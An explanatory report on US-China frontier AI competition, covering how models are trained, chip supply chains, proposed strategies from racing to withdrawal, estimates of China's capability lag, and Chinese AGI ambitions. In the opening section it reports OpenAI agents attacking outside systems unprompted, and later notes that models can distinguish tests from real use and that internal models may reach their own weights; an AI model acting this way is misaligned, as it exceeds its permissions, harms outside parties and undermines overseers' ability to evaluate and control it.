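# US-China AI competition and the option of American withdrawal

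## What are the options before the United States?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest American models. The strongest Chinese models, built by companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are months behind. American politicians of both parties have mostly argued about how to stay ahead. In 2026 the debate widened to include whether American companies should slow down or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to drive the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act on computers by themselves, had attacked outside systems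 without being asked to.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model. They first collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples while software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

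The result is a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples and reward it for good answers. They use human ratings for matters of taste and automatic checks for mathematics and code. They then add an interface, web access and filters, and release the product. A company can keep the weights private and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

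By early 2026, a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Money does not replace research staff, though. Researchers already had enough data and computing power for the transformer, the network design behind most current models, but someone had to think of it.

Any plan to stop or slow AI has to account for two newer developments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The first is that, since 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, so a model can improve substantially without a new pre-training run. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets followers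 catch up cheaply.

### Who supplies the chips

The computing power that trains and runs AI models, or compute, comes from a supply chain with very few firms at each step, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes. American companies dominate chip design. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google, Amazon and AMD also designed their own chips. Nearly all of these companies send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. This memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited output most in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the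 four largest American designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production.

China has its own chip supply chain, which is weaker at the leading edge. Huawei designs the Ascend series, which made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it has the chips made elsewhere. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese manufacturers can produce 7-nanometre-class processors, comparable to TSMC's 2018 releases, and the analyst Tim Rühlig thinks China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. China is stronger in low-cost models and possibly in electricity and industrial capacity. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, expect the last two to become the real bottlenecks.

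A government that wants to hold back AI development, at home or abroad, could in principle restrict any of its inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these inputs on four properties: whether outsiders can detect their use, whether suppliers can deny someone access, whether anyone can measure them, and whether few firms control the supply.

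| | Detectable | Excludable | Measurable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Research staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is the easiest input to control because it is physical. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Two users cannot use the same chip capacity at the same time, and whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access. A published algorithm has none of these properties. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Staff are also hard to control, because a free country can do little to stop people from thinking or talking.

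The advantage has limits. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, but a single copy of the finished model runs on far less, so controls on compute do little once the weights have leaked or the developer has published them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Even so, compute is the input Washington has acted on, through export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or related services abroad.

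### Five strategies

People who disagree about China often disagree first about what advanced AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Believers in dominance expect the first country to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Believers in extinction expect loss of control, in which the AI acts against human interests and nobody can stop it, so it matters little who built it. A third, looser group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the military balance. Many experts hedge between these views, and the proposed strategies are hedged in the same way.

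**Racing while denying China chips** combines fast development at home with export controls that slow China down. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 made dominance in a global race the national goal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has ranked the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its makers. Amodei linked the race to chips in an early 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, writing that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that once it is clear that the United States will win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the technology.

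**Racing while selling China chips** has the same aim as racing with export controls but takes the opposite approach. Supporters argue that Chinese developers who build on American hardware and software will remain dependent on it, and that Huawei will not gain a captive market. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which would profit from the sales, has long made this argument. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended chip sales in July 2025 as a way to keep Chinese developers hooked on American technology. Policy has moved between the two approaches. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended export controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and it partly relaxed them later that year.

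**Pacing** means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei, who now supports pacing, proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek terms with China. OpenAI called in June 2026 for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement on pacing, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown but, as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

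How much pacing differs from racing depends on how much developers slow down. The plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still includes "holding the line on export controls". Beijing may see this as the same race at a lower speed, and the Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) said that both American camps want to contain China. Under its first, modest speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, likened this to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

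**A mutual pause** is an agreed halt to frontier development that binds both the United States and China. Most advocates of a pause ask for this, though their opponents often respond as if they wanted one country to stop alone. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it accepts that no country will give up its competitive position for long if others do not. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue about this confusion, quotes two more advocates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt together, not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders, then the two governments, then the rest of the world agree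 to stop on condition that the others do.

Amodei's position on a pause has shifted a little. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he still rejected an American pause without China, but said "we should try" for a global one, even though the chances of China joining were "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

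**Withdrawal** means that the United States stops developing frontier AI whether or not other countries stop. Hardly anyone in public life advocates it without conditions. Some activists in the pause movement come close, arguing that an American halt would be better than none because foreign developers would have less to imitate. The closest proposal in Congress is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile article in the Washington Free Beacon, describes it as a ban on building more AI computing capacity in the United States and on related exports. The sponsors say the bill would stop a global race, but it would bind only American builders. If the article's description is right, companies could also keep training AI in their existing data centres.

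### What withdrawal could mean

"Stopping" can refer to quite different policies, and an argument that supports one of them may do nothing for another.

The most complete option is to end all frontier training. Existing models could keep running, so customers would keep their current services but lose future improvements. A law that covered only pre-training would leave a large loophole, since companies could keep raising capabilities through post-training and longer computation. A halt that closed this loophole would do the most to remove the danger of an American system escaping control. It would also leave Chinese developers with no new American models to distil. But the United States would give up the most under this option, because its lead would shrink every month that China continued training.

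A capability ceiling would instead forbid training beyond a set level, such as the level at which a model could carry out AI research by itself. The idea of a danger line has had wide support. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said that AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. China overtaking at once would be somewhat less of a concern under a ceiling, since China would first have to reach the ceiling itself. However, capability is difficult to measure. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, test performance is a poor guide to performance in use, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Several governments use training compute as a proxy, which is easy to count but becomes a less accurate measure of capability as algorithms improve.

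Companies could also continue their research but withhold new models from release. Withdrawing only from the market would preserve most of the American lead and might even protect it. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a rival out four months later. The safety argument for withdrawal mostly fails for this option. Sastry and colleagues warn that a model used only inside its company may be more dangerous than a public one, because it can more easily reach private code and its own weights. Spies could also still steal the model.

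Finally, the United States could stop first and promise to resume if China does not follow by a set date. In Krueger's sequence, by contrast, nobody stops until the others have agreed. The United States would lose roughly the length of the halt plus the time it takes to restart, so the objection that withdrawal gives China a permanent lead is weak against this option. But the policy works only if Washington can tell whether Chinese training has stopped, and if American companies keep their chips and research teams ready to start again.

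The legal instrument matters as much as the wording. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from the earlier debate over pausing, describes a ban on further scaling as promising even before other countries have made progress on enforcement, because of the signal it would send abroad. The essay distinguishes this from a pause by executive order that the next administration would probably overturn. Chinese officials would have reason to make the same distinction, because a halt that may not outlast an election is a conditional stop, whatever its wording.

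## How far behind is China?

How much the United States would give up by stopping depends on how far ahead it is now. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best public American ones. China does better on other measures. Hundreds of millions of its people use AI, and it leads the world in building power stations, installing industrial robots and educating AI researchers.

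### Model capability

Tests stop being useful once good models answer nearly every question correctly, so no single test can track progress over several years. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), much as examiners do to compare students who sat different papers. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), each test has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure then finds the capability that best predicts each model's results. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

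American companies built every model that has led the index since 2023. Epoch AI calculated that, through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

A gap in index points can be converted into months by finding when American models reached the top Chinese model's score. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, with 157.33 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.22, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.55. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level between those two releases, 4.4 to 5.3 months before Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3's score is almost halfway between the other two, which gives a gap of just under five months.

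The pace of progress offers a check. The best public American model in July was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.48 points, 5.15 more than Kimi K3. Between September 2024 and the summer of 2026 the frontier rose by about 14 points a year, so:

5.15 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months

Both results are rough. The 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the true gap could be from three to seven months. The number of months each point represents also varies, and it will fall if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months.

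The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The gap on the ECI is almost the same, since the model scored just below GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. But V4 Pro was probably not China's best model that month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored nearly two points higher on the ECI, although the margins of error overlap. CAISI's estimate may therefore slightly overstate the gap between the two countries.

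CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 in July, but only on hacking, and they did not estimate the gap in months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The models were also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the two countries can build, not what the public can use. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that earlier British tests, on models older than Kimi K3, found open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, down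 from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

The day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. But in its own announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

How far behind China appears depends on the test. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web design based on human votes, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported, but did poorly in advanced mathematics. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly caught Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, according to the Chinese commentator 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that it also came close on the index of the testing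 firm Artificial Analysis. A coding test that requires judgement about unfamiliar systems, on the site of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, had a very different result.

| Test | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Web design, July | Kimi K3: 1,679 | Claude Fable 5: 1,631 |
| Simulated network attack, July | Kimi K3: 17 steps | Best models: 28.5 steps |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7 | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.4 |
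| Artificial Analysis index, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| Surge AI coding test, late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 50.6% |

Estimates of China's lag depend on the tests in the index used. In July, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag at about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.3 months on the ECI. Tests of agents and short coding tasks, at which Chinese models do well, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Companies also revise their indexes, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 points in July. By October there was a harder version of the index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, 11 points more than Kimi K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*.

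Percentages are even more misleading, because a gap that looks negligible can amount to months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Kimi K3's ECI score was also about 3% below Claude Fable 5's, which amounted to a gap of four or five months.

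Chinese models may also do better on benchmarks than in real work. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that this is true of Kimi K3 and that distillation from Claude explains some, but far from all, of its performance. A model trained on another model's answers could learn to do the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks without learning to handle unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit that explanation. The results do not prove it, because a weak score can have other causes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored only 16.1% on the Surge AI test. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in network design.

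Comparing release dates could, however, understate the American lead if Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than American companies do. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a model of similar strength, Fable 5, until 9 June. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could by itself add a month to the lead.

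All the figures in months so far measure how long ago an American model had the capability that China's best model has now. If the United States stopped, the relevant figure would be how long China needed to match the best American model. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The calculation used a preliminary score for Kimi K3, nearly two points below the later one, so the wait may be shorter. It also assumed that Chinese progress would continue at the same rate, which is doubtful if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models.

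### Will the gap widen in 2027?

In late November 2026, several outlets warned that China could fall up to nine months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave that figure on 27 November. It appears to come from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, which The Information reported and Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI*. DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months and guessed that it could reach nine if American companies blocked distillation completely.

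CNBC reported on 29 November that the gap could widen through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia chips and the efforts against distillation. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relayed this report in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the paper that the gap "could persist for quite some time". A state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate China's weakness, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

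After Kimi K3, Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months, and people in China asked whether the country's developers were finished. Like other earlier worries of this kind, this proved premature. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out even though Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their defences against distillation in September. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with less computing power, which *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives as another reason for their progress.

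Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence about chips. Moonshot made it by further post-training Kimi K3, which it had trained partly on Nvidia chips rented abroad, a kind of access that Washington restricted in November. It won't be clear until 2027 whether a Chinese company can train a much larger model without those chips. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, up from three in October. New American models or another revision of the index could explain the wider gap.

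Even a gap of nine months would not be new. It would take China back to roughly where CAISI placed DeepSeek in April.

### Adoption, electricity and talent

By the middle of 2026, over 700 million Chinese people had used generative AI, according to an October estimate from the China Internet Network Information Center that Tao cites. That is about half the population, but it includes people who only ask everyday questions. Evidence about companies is thinner. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, asserts that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than China is.

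Chinese models are also popular abroad because they are cheap and many are open-weight. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, writes in his 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April were Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Its rankings probably overstate China's share because they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

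On the resources behind AI, Graylin writes that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. By his account, about half of all AI researchers were born and educated in China, though they don't necessarily all work there. China also produces 41% of the most important AI papers, according to the Stanford index. The United States leads in private investment, with $285.9 billion, and in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 by the same index's count.

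These strengths matter at different times. Spare electricity does little for China's frontier models while chips are scarce, but it would matter a lot if China could make enough chips of its own. Robots and factories could help China get more output from a slightly weaker model.

### What a lead of some months is worth

If AI keeps improving at a steady pace, a five-month lead is worth about six ECI points. The leader sells better products and may for a while be better at finding security flaws, but the follower has the same capability five months later. How quickly each country puts its models to use could easily matter more, because a military that uses year-old models gains little from a five-month lead at the frontier. Graylin notes that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and he thinks Chinese agencies have far fewer delays.

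Recursive self-improvement would change this. If progress became five times faster once AI reached a certain level, and the United States got there five months before China, American models would gain about 29 points in those five months. Chinese models would gain six, reaching the level where the American models started. The lead would still be five months, but the gap in capability would have grown from six points to 29, or about two years of progress at the old pace. If progress only doubled in speed, the gap would be 12 points.

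In this example China then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. The gap would continue to grow if the American speed-up kept increasing, or if China lacked the compute to match it. It would shrink if spies stole the American model, if the methods leaked, or if progress ran into limits that more AI researchers could not overcome.

Graylin doubts that even a large gap would last, noting that the American nuclear monopoly ended after four years. He argues that a country that reached superintelligence first might have only weeks or months to exploit it, and could turn it into dominance only through an all-out first strike with an untested system. This is a good objection to the idea that whoever is ahead wins automatically. It is less convincing if the leader could use those months to block a rival's progress without a war, for example by disabling its data centres through cyberattacks.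 A five-month lead could therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research and whether the leader is willing to use its advantage.

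## Is China racing toward superintelligence?

The Chinese government has not announced a race to superintelligence, and its plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy. But the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, three of China's leading AI companies, talk openly of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Alibaba's chief executive expects superintelligence to follow.

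### What the government plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its broadest plan since then is AI Plus, set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The plan covers six fields, including industry, consumption and public services, in detail that extends to crop breeding and housekeeping. It aims for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but does not define the rate. The follow-up plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, also emphasizes adopting AI. Under that plan, officials are to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for others.

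AI Plus mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. China's top economic planning body, which coordinates the policy, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer takes as a sign that the government has not committed to any one approach. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than one that rivals the human mind.

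Parts of AI Plus would still help a frontier project. The State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, for new model designs and for long-term state funding. It also wants officials to become better at using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security".

Beijing's spending and chip allocation are better evidence of its aims than its wording. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a major state investment in a crash programme for AGI. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's compute, as a large state-led attempt would require. It has even held back its own developers. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese companies still needed Beijing's approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by Lutnick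 suggesting that Nvidia had sold none in China by the spring of 2026. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably have let them buy the chips. Beijing seems to care more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, a goal for the next decade.

State money does reach the developers. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. In May 2026 a state-backed chip fund was due to be a lead investor in DeepSeek, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026).

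### What the heads of the companies say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met potential investors on 20 May 2026, and in July a transcript of the meeting spread on Chinese social media. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript is authentic. Huxiu warns in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) that software transcribed the recording and may have got names and numbers wrong. The transcript's main point, that Liang puts AGI research ahead of commercial products, is still credible because TMTPost reported it two days after the meeting, before the leak.

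In the transcript, Liang describes AGI as a series of steps. Models have learned to reason in writing, and developers are now turning them into agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after training ends. A "singularity" at which models improve themselves comes after that, and robots come last. Liang called computing power the biggest constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, which Liang estimated at about a tenth of what the American leaders have.

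Yet Liang does not seem to run the company as if it were in a race. Staff have no performance targets or compulsory overtime, and they spend at least half their time on research they choose themselves. Liang also intends to keep publishing DeepSeek's strongest models, which is hard to reconcile with a bid for dominance because rivals could run them too. He could change his mind once a model was powerful enough.

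Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone further in public. In a September 2025 speech, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and that AI would then move on to superintelligence. He expects future models to build their own training infrastructure, improve their own data and redesign themselves. "Once that singularity is crossed, humanity will effectively press the 'accelerator,'" he said. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, called this the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. Wu had a commercial interest in promoting it, since Alibaba rents out computing power and was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years. But *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that he returned to the theme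 that November at a state-run internet conference, so Beijing evidently did not object to it.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, discussed the pursuit of AGI in an early 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He envisioned the company as a mixture of OpenAI's idealism and the business sense of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2026 he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit, with Zhipu's founder and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

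Prominent Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argues that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world, whereas Liang would leave robots until the end.

### How the claim of a race reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan, and companies soon used those fears to their advantage. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in public money that same year by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

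The fears became policy after the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The report recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was among the people behind the chip controls of October 2022. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the analyst Paul Triolo also traces the policy to AI safety researchers, who had proposed restricting compute to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. By his account, the proposal narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to restraining China.

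After the release of ChatGPT, senior Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI was near and might give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

The Trump administration often used the word "race" to mean a competition for customers and technical standards rather than for superintelligence. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". China is certainly competing for customers and standards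 too. AI Plus calls for China to "take the lead" in integrating AI across the economy and to develop internationally influential open-source projects.

### Did Americans invent the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to superintelligence is a "dangerous fiction". He writes that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to his article with Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and the country's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. On this view, the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use China as a justification.

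There is plenty of evidence that American AI companies benefit from the story that China is racing toward superintelligence. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race framing as an asset that wins American AI companies their government's support.

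The lobbying does not settle what China is doing, because people with something to gain can still be right. The company statements are the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh. At least three of China's leading developers are pursuing AGI, and the heads of two of them have described self-improving AI as a stage on the way. Transformer counters that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what American ones do. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition when companies cannot buy the chips they want. Liang told investors that he believed in making models larger and that a shortage of compute had kept DeepSeek from testing how far that approach would go.

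Others reply that the Chinese military could take over what civilian companies build. Triolo answered in 2025 that the companies with China's most advanced models had little or no connection to the armed forces, but that is weak evidence of what they would do under orders. Graylin, who agrees that China is not sprinting towards AGI, concedes that the state can direct these companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake. The state recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. If Beijing came to see superintelligence as decisive, it could probably turn several commercial projects into a national one quite quickly.

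Beijing's aims could also be secret, or they could change. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". A secret frontier project would be hard to sustain, because it would need a large share of the country's scarce chips and the companies would notice that they were missing. A change of aims is much more plausible. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the Five-Year Plan mentioned general AI and before fears of recursive self-improvement reached the top of American politics. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story of a race could come true if China believes it, and Rendall and colleagues share this concern. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

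The evidence suggests that China's government is competing over adoption, chips and influence, while some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI as fast as their compute allows. This is a narrower claim than the one common in Washington. Those companies could build superintelligence without a state programme, but probably later than if Beijing had made it a priority.

### How carefully does each country build?

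China regulates its AI companies more tightly than the United States does. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and writes that the government reviews models before public release. AI Plus calls for better security assessments, better systems for registering AI with the authorities, and procedures for risk warnings and emergencies. According to The Wire China, the State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and a 2024 resolution proposed a national system of AI security oversight.

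Much of this addresses dangers other than loss of control. The translators of AI Plus explain that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, so a Chinese promise of "AI safety" may refer to protection against hackers. The technical risks that AI Plus names are opaque models, hallucinations (confident but false answers) and bias. Developers also censor sensitive political topics to comply with the rules. A model could satisfy all these concerns and still pursue goals that its makers did not intend.

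A review before release may also come too late, because a model that began to improve itself would probably do so inside the company, before regulators saw it. For other dangers, such as help with weapons, the review matters more in China than it would in the United States, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

Triolo writes that in late 2024 and early 2025, around the time of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Chinese developers released some advanced models without the safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Anthropic and others prioritise. Anthropic apparently tested V3 and R1 and found that they posed no such risk, but those models were much weaker than the ones Chinese companies publish today. China has been building up its own expertise in testing. In February 2025 it launched a network of research bodies as its counterpart to other countries'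 AI safety institutes. Triolo, who attended a closed-door meeting at the network's debut in Paris, describes the network's work on testing models as advanced.

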